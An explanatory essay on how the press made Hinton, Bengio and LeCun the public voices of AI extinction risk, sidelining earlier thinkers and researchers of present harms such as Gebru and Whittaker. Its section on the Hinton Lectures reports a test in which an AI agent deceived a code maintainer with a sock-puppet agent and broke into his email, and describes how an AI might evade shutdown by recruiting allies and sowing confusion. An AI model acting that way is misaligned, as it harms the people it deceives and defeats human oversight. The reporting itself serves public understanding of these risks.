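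Khatchadourian found Hinton and Bostrom talking as the conference wound down. Hinton said he expected real AI "no sooner than 2070" and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless." He was probably echoing Bostrom's phrase. But when Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton talked about misuse: "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

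Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents, and said that less intelligent things did not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. He mentioned one exception, a baby and its mother. He still made the same argument, with the same exception, after he became famous for his warnings.

Hinton's sudden change of mind in 2023 was mainly about timing, since he had already doubted in 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine. The change was still important, because a danger that might be five years away is more urgent than one 55 years away. After he left Google, the *New Yorker*'s radio show introduced him as someone who "has come to have concerns" about AI, although the magazine had already printed some of those concerns.

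The 2015 conversation also makes Hinton's later account of his motives look incomplete. In 2023 he told Lazarus that the risks had looked distant and uncertain until very recently, but in 2015 he had seemed fairly sure that his work would be used for political terror, which is a grave risk. He later denied feeling any "guilty regret". A critic could reply that he had foreseen terrible uses for his work and carried on because he enjoyed it. That would be harsh, since he was chatting before drinks and may have thought the benefits were greater. Still, reporters have rarely asked why he carried on, which is a more interesting question than whether he regrets his life's work.

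### Coverage before 2023

The earlier thinkers had already drawn public attention before Hinton's warnings. Bostrom's book was a *New York Times* best seller that Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended. Urban (2015) opened *The AI Revolution*, a long explainer on the blog Wait But Why, with a quotation from Bostrom and asked whether AI would bring immortality or extinction. Russell gave the BBC's prestigious Reith Lectures in 2021.

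People who had long warned of extinction found it harder to get respect than attention. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, brought colleagues together at Asilomar in California to discuss long-term dangers, including Good's intelligence explosion. One of the organizers remembered the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, which put off serious academics. Khatchadourian wrote about Bostrom at length and mostly with respect, but also described the "half-crazy Internet ecosystem" where the ideas had formed and the band on Bostrom's ankle with contact details for the company that would freeze his body.

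Khatchadourian saw a change at the start of 2015, when "credentialled" people like the astrophysicist Martin Rees joined Bostrom's old internet circle in speaking up. The press told much the same story in 2023, with Hinton and Bengio as the people whose credentials made the fear respectable.

The press had already begun to credit fewer people. Khatchadourian discusses Bostrom's "instrumental goals" without mentioning Omohundro, and refers to Yudkowsky only as the primary founder of the Singularity Institute. Bostrom's post at Oxford probably made him easier to put at the center of a profile.

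In *Superintelligence* (2016), a skeptical talk published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski listed those who found Bostrom persuasive as Stephen Hawking, Musk and "a whole raft of Silicon Valley investors and billionaires". He could have added Russell, an AI researcher, but it was still easy to describe the worry as one held by people outside the field. That description was no longer plausible once Hinton and Bengio had signed the extinction statement.

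### Sidelined or helped?

Since 2023 there have been signs that the laureates displaced the older thinkers as the press's experts on extinction risk. One is the Associated Press's emphasis on insiders in its story on Hinton's departure. When Hinton, Bengio and Russell published a paper on extreme AI risks in *Science* in 2024, the University of Oxford (2024) told reporters that Hinton was the world's most-cited computer scientist and that Russell had co-written the standard textbook. Russell had also written a well-known book on the paper's subject, which would have been a better reason for reporters to call him.

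Yudkowsky didn't need Hinton's help to become famous. *TIME* published his essay demanding a worldwide halt to advanced AI on 29 March 2023, a month before Hinton's departure from Google became news. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data center by airstrike, and the next day a reporter asked about the essay at a White House briefing. The book he wrote with Nate Soares became a best seller in 2025, and the *New York Times* profiled him as "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom". "Prophet" is a less flattering title than "godfather" because it implies a claim to see the future.

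Russell testified alongside Bengio and Dario Amodei at a US Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2023. Max Tegmark, who has run the Future of Life Institute since long before ChatGPT, was Bengio's partner in the Munk Debate.

Bostrom became less visible, but the laureates may have had little to do with it. In January 2023 he apologized for a racist email he sent to an internet discussion list in 1996, which gave reporters a reason to quote other people. Oxford closed his institute in 2024. Omohundro has the strongest case for having been neglected, since his argument is widely repeated but rarely with his name. However, the press had overlooked him long before it began covering Hinton's fears.

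Some of the older thinkers clearly find the laureates useful. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, has Yudkowsky and Soares among its co-authors. Its first section begins by naming Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, "the three most cited living scientists in the field of AI", as signers of the extinction statement. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, warns that companies have an incentive to create hype, then points to Hinton and Bengio as people outside the companies who expect superintelligence "in as little as five years". Both men had given a range of five to 20 years, but the institute quotes only the alarming end.

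The laureates' support both helps and complicates MIRI's case, because their views differ somewhat from MIRI's. Readers who trust MIRI because of Hinton are relying on him for conclusions he hasn't reached. Bensinger and colleagues expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They quote Hinton's estimate of 10% within 20 years, along with his remark in April 2024 that he really thinks the risk is "more than 50%". Hinton has explained that his lower figures take into account the views of less worried colleagues. Even his higher figure is well short of MIRI's view, and he wants development to continue, while Yudkowsky wants to stop it.

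The laureates plausibly helped those who had warned of extinction for decades be heard, and this fits the change since Cegłowski's talk. This is hard to prove because, at about the same time, ChatGPT made everyone who had predicted powerful AI seem more worth listening to.

### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues published a paper on Good's old idea. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* examines what happens if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Hinton is the fifth author, Horvitz, who had organized the skeptical meeting in 2009, is the sixth, and Bengio is the seventh. The others include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

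In his book, Bostrom had defined the speed of a system's improvement as the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve further. If the system does the work itself, the effort grows as it gets better, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on whether the effort or the difficulty grows faster.

Chan and colleagues describe this balance with a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about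 a year and a half.

Several things could hinder an explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether this would be a bottleneck mixed. Training a large model can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are, and Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much that would slow an explosion. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one. They mention extinction as the most extreme result of losing control, not as a forecast.

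Chan and colleagues credit Turing and Good at the start of their paper, but they cite nothing by Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Omohundro in the main text. Authors often cite whoever had an idea first, and for the intelligence explosion that was Good. Still, Bostrom devoted a chapter to the question Chan and colleagues try to answer, and a reader of their paper would not learn that anyone had worked on it between the 1960s and the last few years.

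News coverage credited even fewer people. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported the paper for Axios as a warning from "AI pioneers". Hinton is the only author he names, and the others appear by job title or not at all. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, put Hinton and Bengio in the headline and named six authors near the top, but not Alan Chan, the first author. In Romania, Jucan's (2026) headline, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, attributed the worry to "the godfathers of AI". The Korean report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) named five of the 22 authors, starting with Hinton and Bengio, and left out Chan.

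The strongest claim came from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, where 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* called the paper the first by "AI godfather" Hinton on self-improving AI and the most systematic formal study of the intelligence explosion so far. Hinton was more modest, writing on X on 3 October that the idea had been around for a long time but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

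Chan was the obvious person to explain the new paper. He works at GovAI, which researches AI governance, and that March he had published a paper on measuring the automation of AI research. Reporters could have put Hinton in the headline and still told readers who the first author was. Chan probably had no reason to complain, though, since a technical paper on returns to research effort would hardly have made the news in Bucharest and Seoul without Hinton's name. Reporters also paid little attention to the third author, Andrew Barto, who has a Turing Award of his own but isn't one of the "godfathers".

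### The Hinton Lectures

Six weeks later, Hinton used his fame to promote Paul Christiano, who lectured in Toronto on three evenings from 9 to 11 November. Hinton introduced him on the first night and returned on the last for a conversation and questions. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* describes Hinton as the "Godfather of AI" and the host of the series, which brings AI safety researchers to a general audience.

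Christiano has written about alignment, the problem of getting AI to want what its makers intend, for more than a decade. At OpenAI he developed a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, which later helped make ChatGPT possible. He founded the Alignment Research Center, and he and Bengio were on the panel that reviewed *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for its 2023 summit. He had also just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he isn't an outsider.

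Christiano opened with the claim he considered most important, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" over the coming three years. By his definition, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), a takeover means that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die". According to Wells's subtitle, a top researcher had said that AI will probably kill most of us, which is a much stronger claim than Christiano's opening one. Christiano has long distinguished a takeover from the death of most people. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%.

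Christiano also described how a machine might avoid being switched off, which Hinton usually leaves vague. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. This claim is more about politics than neural networks, so Christiano may also be speaking outside his expertise, but a political scientist could at least check it.

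One of his examples came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. As Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and vouched for the code, and it broke into the maintainer's email. Omohundro's chess robot was a thought experiment, but this agent actually deceived a person and broke into an account, only as a means of completing its task.

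The coverage divided attention more evenly than it had in September. Gibbs's headline calls Christiano simply "expert", and her article mentions Hinton only as the host. Field opens with the "godfather of AI", but most of her alarming quotes come from Christiano. She also reports that Hinton admitted he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that machines smarter than people would be a good thing, though he had told Bostrom something different in 2015.

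Hinton also sits on the committee that nominates the lecturers, with Beth Barnes of the testing organization METR, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Each year, he can use his name to draw an audience for someone who has worked on the problem longer than he has.

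## Which other researchers and concerns did the panel of three leave out?

The angriest complaints about Hinton's fame came from researchers who study the harm AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of low-paid workers. Two of them had led Google's AI ethics team, and both lost their jobs more than two years before Hinton resigned from the company. News stories about extinction risk also seem to have rarely featured other Turing Award winners, scientists outside North America and Europe, or specialists in biology and war.

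### Timnit Gebru and the paper on language models

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She was already known for a study of face-analysis software that she published with Joy Buolamwini while working at Microsoft. The software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and white men 0.8% of the time, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023).

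In 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues wrote a paper about large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarized the four risks in the draft. Training the models takes a great deal of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change benefit least from them. The models learn from more text than anyone can check for racist and sexist material. Money and effort go into making models better at manipulating language, which leaves less for building ones that might understand it. The models also write so fluently that people can easily use them to deceive others.

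The published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) explains why a larger collection of text isn't necessarily fairer. Young people and people in rich countries are overrepresented on the internet, and each step in collecting and filtering the text tends to keep the dominant views. A filter that deletes pages containing certain sexual words, for example, also removes pages where gay people use those words about themselves. A model trained on the text then reproduces the imbalance. When researchers gave GPT-2 the words "the man worked as", it continued with "a car salesman", but after "the woman worked as", it continued with "a prostitute".

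Gebru and Google disagree about how she left. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that in November 2020 a vice president, Megan Kacholia, told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Kacholia gave a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio (Yoshua's brother), but he could only read it aloud to Gebru. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. The following Tuesday she offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made its reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was stable. She also wrote to a mailing list for women at Google's main AI laboratory, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices".

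Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, citing her message to the mailing list as behavior unfit for a manager. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. "Resigned" is a poor description, because she had raised the possibility of leaving only on a condition and at a later date, and she lost access to her account overnight.

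Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published Gebru's email and one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, giving the company's reasons. Dean wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline instead of two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. But Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his own papers for confidential material and never for the quality of their references.

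Dean had a point about energy. The paper's most striking estimate is 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, when the average person is responsible for about five tons a year. But that estimate was for an unusual procedure that searches through many possible designs. Training Google's model BERT once produced less than a four-hundredth as much. A reviewer could reasonably have asked for another paragraph on this, but it's hard to see why it would justify withdrawing the paper, which an academic conference accepted. Columbia Journalism Review noted that many critics suspected the real problem was that the paper criticized systems central to Google's business.

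By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest, MIT Technology Review reported. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had taken confidential documents. People inside the company told Simonite that she had been searching her email for evidence of discrimination. Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure that month and promised a clearer process for approving papers, according to NDTV, but never released the findings. Dean apologized for how the company had handled her exit.

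When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said the most immediate danger was a flood of false photos, videos and text. Gebru and her colleagues had already warned about convincing machine-written falsehoods in the paper that preceded her own exit from Google, so the press was partly reporting an older warning as Hinton's.

Other parts of the paper have aged worse. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" said that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating the form of language. Whatever "understanding" means, that was a poor guide to systems that were finding unknown software flaws five years later. Like LeCun, the paper underestimated what the models would be able to do. But biased and deceptive output does harm whether or not the model understands it.

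"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gave advice closer to Bengio's than either side usually admits. It urged companies to weigh the costs before building larger models. The 2023 pause letter, which Bengio signed, cited the paper and asked companies to pause at the level of GPT-4. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors publicly rejected the letter because they thought it focused on imaginary future machines instead of the companies building real ones.

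### The "redemption tour"

Meredith Whittaker organized Google employees in 2017 and 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to build image-recognition software for American military drones. She left in 2019, and she and Google disagree about whether she was forced out. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, an interview from the week of Hinton's resignation, she called his appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took risks much earlier in their careers, and that she had not seen him at the Maven protests. Farrell had similarly complained in 2020 that repentant technology executives overshadow activists.

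The same week, Margaret Mitchell told the Associated Press that she was upset by Hinton's silence while he held a powerful position. She says in O'Brien (2023), *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that Hinton has the "privilege" of skipping over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google and did not comment on her firing because colleagues he knew well and trusted disagreed about it. That is a fair reason not to take her side in a personnel dispute, but a weaker reason to stay silent on whether a company should stop its researchers from publishing criticism of its products, since he could have discussed that without judging her conduct. He has also said that he censored himself while Google employed him, which is close to how his critics describe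 his silence.

On 2 May 2023 Jake Tapper of CNN asked Hinton about Gebru. Hinton answered that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. Whittaker found this stunning. She took him to mean that the harms were not existential to him, because he was rich and none of them affected his life.

Hinton and Whittaker were using "existential" differently. In debates about AI, an existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, and by that definition Hinton's remark is almost a truism. Whittaker meant that these harms can destroy the lives of the people they affect. In one case *Rolling Stone* described, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours after face-recognition software wrongly matched her to a carjacking. Even on Hinton's definition, the size of a danger isn't enough to decide what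 deserves attention now. The danger must also be reasonably likely, and Hinton has called his own estimate of that likelihood a wild guess.

Whittaker's case against the extinction argument is less convincing than her case against Hinton's conduct. She said there was no evidence that the models have "the spark of consciousness", but the argument depends only on a machine planning well. She also said that people could still unplug the servers. That was true in 2023, but the argument is about a future system that would try to stop them.

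CNN's written report of the interview, Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, doesn't mention Gebru or the question about her. It does report that Hinton was alarmed, that he had not signed the pause letter, and that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was also worried.

*Rolling Stone* profiled Gebru, Buolamwini and three others that August. Safiya Noble had found that a Google search for "Black girls" returned pornography. Rumman Chowdhury had led the team at Twitter that found its image-cropping software favored white women's faces. Seeta Peña Gangadharan studied how automated systems decide who gets housing or welfare. One woman her team interviewed had repeatedly failed to get housing in Los Angeles because of a computed "vulnerability index". She got a review only after she cornered a city official at a public event.

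When the magazine asked Hinton whether he stood by what he had told CNN, he said he did, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". The writer summed this up as Hinton being more concerned about "his hypothetical than the present reality". That is accurate about how he ranked the two concerns, but it leaves out that he also called the present one urgent.

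Chowdhury explained the ranking by saying that the worried people tend to be rich, white or male enough to escape discrimination, so they look for dangers elsewhere. This may well explain why some people notice one danger before another, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real. Her better objection is that people who say they may build something capable of killing everyone also present themselves as the only people skilled enough to prevent it. This objection applies more to company executives than to Hinton, who had left his company, but reporters encourage the claim when they ask only people who build AI what should be done about the danger.

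These researchers did have public attention. Gebru discussed AI bias on national television in December 2021 (transcript in PBS 2021), and Buolamwini met President Biden in the summer of 2023. Their subjects also get far more coverage than extinction does, as the count by Allaham and colleagues showed. But in 2023 these researchers had nothing like Hinton's standing, which made his alarm news in itself.

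### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Many critics went further and said that talk of extinction distracts from harm already happening. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that a large enough danger deserves attention even if it isn't very likely.

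*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into checkable steps. Critics point out that since 2023 investment in AI has grown and technology executives have become more prominent in debates about regulation. To blame talk of extinction, they would have to show that it caused these changes and led people to neglect present harms. A simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT impressed investors at the same time as it frightened other people. But the paper accepts that talk of extinction could distract if it is very abstract and explicitly plays down current harms. Hinton came close to doing this on CNN, but not in *Rolling Stone*.

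The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening sentences about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

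The extinction headlines made people rate AI's ability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought were more likely than extinction.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | Earlier study | Third study (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
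| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 figure suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the effect did not reappear in the larger third study. Of the other figures, only the +0.18 remained significant after the correction, and it suggests that reading about extinction can make people slightly more worried about present harms too.

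These results are good evidence that starting to fear extinction doesn't make readers stop caring about discrimination. They are much weaker evidence about competition for attention. Survey participants can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has limited time. Participants also answered just after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show the effect of three years of such headlines. And the headlines probably didn't include a famous scientist telling readers that other people's concerns were less serious.

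Hoes states the result more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, regulators' attention or the choice of experts.

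The only evidence on those questions is individual examples, and they are mixed. Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of headlines about extinction, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. At the British government's summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with the misuse of advanced AI, sudden advances in its abilities or the loss of control over it, and the fourth dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. At least one funder had not lost interest in Gebru's work. The Ford Foundation gave her new research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023.

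The two concerns can also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. For instance, a country flooded with false information would probably handle an engineered epidemic badly. If that's right, even someone concerned only with human survival would have reason to read Gebru's work.

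### Other prizewinners and other countries

Reporters who wanted a Turing Award winner's opinion could have asked others besides these three. Andrew Yao, who won in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He was the third author of the 2023 position paper on losing control of AI, which the press reported as a warning from Hinton and Bengio. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto received the award in 2025 for developing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton has argued that AI will eventually succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

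Sutton's view doesn't fall between Hinton's and LeCun's. He expects machines to take over from us, as Hinton fears, but he doesn't think it would be a disaster. If the panel had been the 2025 winners, the press would have been asking whether human extinction is bad instead of the more familiar question it covered.

Hinton, a computer scientist in Toronto, was making a claim about Chinese politics when he objected to the pause letter on the grounds that China would carry on regardless. Yao, whom the panel left out, would be a much better person to ask whether China might agree to limits on dangerous AI, because he has discussed shared limits with Bengio, Russell and other scientists at international meetings.

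Scientists from poorer countries might reject the choice of subject. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI does in the global South. One of its examples is organized misinformation in Kenya, which began before chatbots existed. Workers in Kenya also helped train chatbots. *Rolling Stone* reported that some content moderators there took home as little as $1.32 an hour for watching videos of child sexual abuse, murder and suicide to help train ChatGPT to recognize explicit content.

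### A different list of names

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. The headline of Constantin's (2026) report, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, began with "Nobel and Turing winners". The Turing winner was Judea Pearl, who received the award for work on probability and cause. The site did not list Hinton, Bengio or LeCun that day. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

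The list includes people from different camps that the press had built around the three laureates. Chowdhury, who had mocked the "doomers" in *Rolling Stone*, signed alongside Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. Gary Marcus also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer a survey he thought was written for doomers, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They could agree because the statement is about one company's conduct, and signing it didn't require estimating the risk of extinction.

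The signers also included experts from other fields, among them the law professors Laurence Tribe, Lawrence Lessig and Katharina Pistor, Oliver Hart, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on contracts, and Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild. Such people can judge whether a company has kept its promises at least as well as a computer scientist can. That isn't true of every famous signer, since the list includes a particle physicist and several pure mathematicians. Nearly everyone with a listed affiliation worked in North America or Europe, and the most obvious exception was a former prime minister of Nepal.

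The Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of weakening its safety policy in February and lobbying against safety bills. When Coxon's resignation brought criticism in September, an Anthropic spokesperson had said the company was always open about the risks and built some of the industry's strongest safeguards into its models, The Next Web reported.

Coxon's resignation had already brought new people into extinction stories, but they came from a narrow group. The three colleagues Fortune (2026) named as supporting him all worked on safety at Anthropic.

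Specialists in war and disease have had less attention, although some have studied the question directly. In 2025 researchers at RAND, an institute that has analyzed nuclear strategy since the 1940s, examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the planet. They could neither show that AI would succeed by any of these routes nor rule it out. Their analysis is much closer to the explanation Marcus asked for than anything the three laureates have offered.

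Labor organizers may have something to contribute on extinction risk, because people have to build any dangerous system. Whittaker told Fast Company that workers have great power when they refuse together. Hinton had said on CNN that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker agreed but doubted that it was more effective. If a laboratory starts training a system that its own staff consider deadly, her experience of organizing engineers could be more useful than another estimate of the odds.

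### "Godfather" and "godmother"

Whittaker also sharply criticized the "godfather" title. She said that women, particularly Black women and other women of color, had generally raised the earliest and most specific concerns about AI, and that people found them easy to ignore. When Hinton spoke, she said, the reaction was "Well, finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true."

Hinton explains the name by saying that he brought up a generation of researchers, which fits the ordinary meaning of "godfather." But the press used it to mean the man who made AI, as if he were its father. Parents have a claim to be heard about their child that neighbors don't have, so the title suggests who owns the field as well as who started it. It makes Gebru seem like an outsider who is interfering, though she worked on the same technology at the same company as Hinton.

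The press later called Fei-Fei Li the "godmother of AI". Li, who was Gebru's adviser at Stanford, created ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs that Hinton's students used to train their famous neural network in 2012. The network couldn't have learned to recognize objects without those photographs, so she has a good claim to a place beside the three men. She has said that she disliked the title but accepted it because people readily call men the founders or godfathers of a science.

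Her reasoning is sensible, given that women were only 6% of the highly cited academics in the Oxford study. But adding a godmother still presents the field as the work of a founding family. Simonite mentions that Li's project paid contractors small sums to label the images, and they have no such title. The title is also a poor guide to a person's views, since Li opposed SB 1047 and two of the godfathers supported it.

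The *New York Times* did not use the word "godfather" on its front page of 2 May 2023. Its headline, "He Warns of Risks of AI He Helped Create", gave the reason Hinton mattered, and "helped" implied that others had contributed too.

### The case for a few familiar names

Reporters can reasonably defend quoting the same three people. Most news stories are short, and each unfamiliar expert needs a sentence of introduction. A 600-word story that quoted ten people would have at most 60 words for each, including the introduction, and readers would probably remember none of them. A familiar name also gets people to read about a difficult subject. Any selection leaves out somebody with a good claim to be included, and an editor can fairly say that a story about extinction isn't the place for a full account of face recognition.

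This is a good argument for quoting few people, but not for quoting the same people each time. O'Brien's story for the Associated Press appeared two days after the news of Hinton's resignation and is under a thousand words long. It quotes Hinton and Bengio, includes Margaret Mitchell's explanation of why she was angry with Hinton, and ends with Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the paper that introduced the design behind ChatGPT. Gomez, who ran an AI company in which Hinton had invested, thought the talk of extinction was harming practical policy efforts. LeCun appears only in a sentence about the prize.
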